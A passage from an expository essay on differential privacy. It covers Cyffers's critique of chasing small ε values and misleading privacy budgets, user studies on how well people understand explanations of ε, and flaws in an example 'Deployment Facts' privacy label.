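Cyffers's third argument is that chasing small values of ε distorts research, because people find ways to lower the number without improving privacy. In her example, n people train a model together, and each adds enough noise to have a budget of ε even against the server. The combined result then has a budget of roughly ε/√n against outsiders, so with 10,000 people, an ε of 1 becomes 0.01. The noise is the same, but the smaller number assumes that everyone trusts the server. Researchers can also protect only the labels, although the rest of the data may reveal them.

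Plenty of evidence supports this argument. For example, many published runs shuffled their data but reported the smaller ε calculated for independent draws. Cyffers also worries that reviewers reject promising methods because their ε is too large, but she offers no data on this. Switching to another measure would not remove the incentive, because a company could just as easily advertise a small μ per sentence or a low risk based on an unrealistic baseline.

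Cyffers criticises Apple's early system for advertising an ε of 1 while allowing 16 per day, and says that developers who can only reach a high ε should not claim full privacy. Some tasks, such as predicting which advertisement a particular person will click, may be impossible to do well without learning the information that needs protection. Both sides want small budgets where possible and object to misleading claims, but they disagree about whether a weak guarantee is worth having when a strong one would ruin the model. A weak guarantee is usually worth having if the developer would otherwise train without any, provided that nobody presents it as strong.

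### Do people understand the explanations?

People rarely get a say in the budget used for their data, and they would need to understand it to have a say. In 2021, Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed more than 2,000 people about descriptions of differential privacy like those that companies and news media use. People cared about the kinds of leaks that differential privacy limits, but the descriptions gave them haphazard and sometimes false expectations of what it would do.

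In 2022, Daniel Franzen and colleagues tested ways of explaining privacy risk that they had borrowed from medicine. They showed 343 people online either a numerical statement of the risk or the kind of description without numbers that is common today. Both groups understood the risk about equally well, but those who saw numbers were less confident. With several formats, including the one without numbers, people less comfortable with numbers overestimated how well they had understood, so they might agree to share data without asking for the information they needed.

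Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2023. They gave 963 people a hypothetical request for data and explained ε in one of three ways: odds in words, odds with a picture, or examples of the noisy results the system might publish. A comparison group read a standard description that left out ε. The researchers tested how well people understood the risk and asked whether they felt they understood the protection and had enough information to decide. The explanations with odds worked better than the examples and the standard description. People who learned about ε were more willing to share their data, but less so when the protection was weaker.

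The two studies used different explanations and comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that ordinary people can use a number if it describes their own chances, but that numbers alone don't help everyone. The odds also have to come from the right calculation, because odds calculated from the (ε, δ) pair alone could be easy to understand and still mislead people about a network trained with Gaussian noise.

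Later work has studied more than ε. In 2024, Mary Anne Smart and colleagues tested labels, like those on food, that list what differential privacy does and doesn't prevent. The labels gave people more accurate expectations than explanations of how the noise works did, and adding a short explanation of the method increased trust.

Labels can also repeat common mistakes. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, an example label for organisations that use differential privacy, lists an ε of 2 at a δ of 1e-7 and marks only values of ε above 20 as "non-ideal". It describes δ as the probability that privacy fails, a misreading that Kazan and colleagues warn against. It also lists a ρ of 3.85, which for Gaussian noise would mean an ε of about 18 at a δ of 1e-7. A reader comparing this label with another could not tell whether the 2 or the 18 described the real protection.
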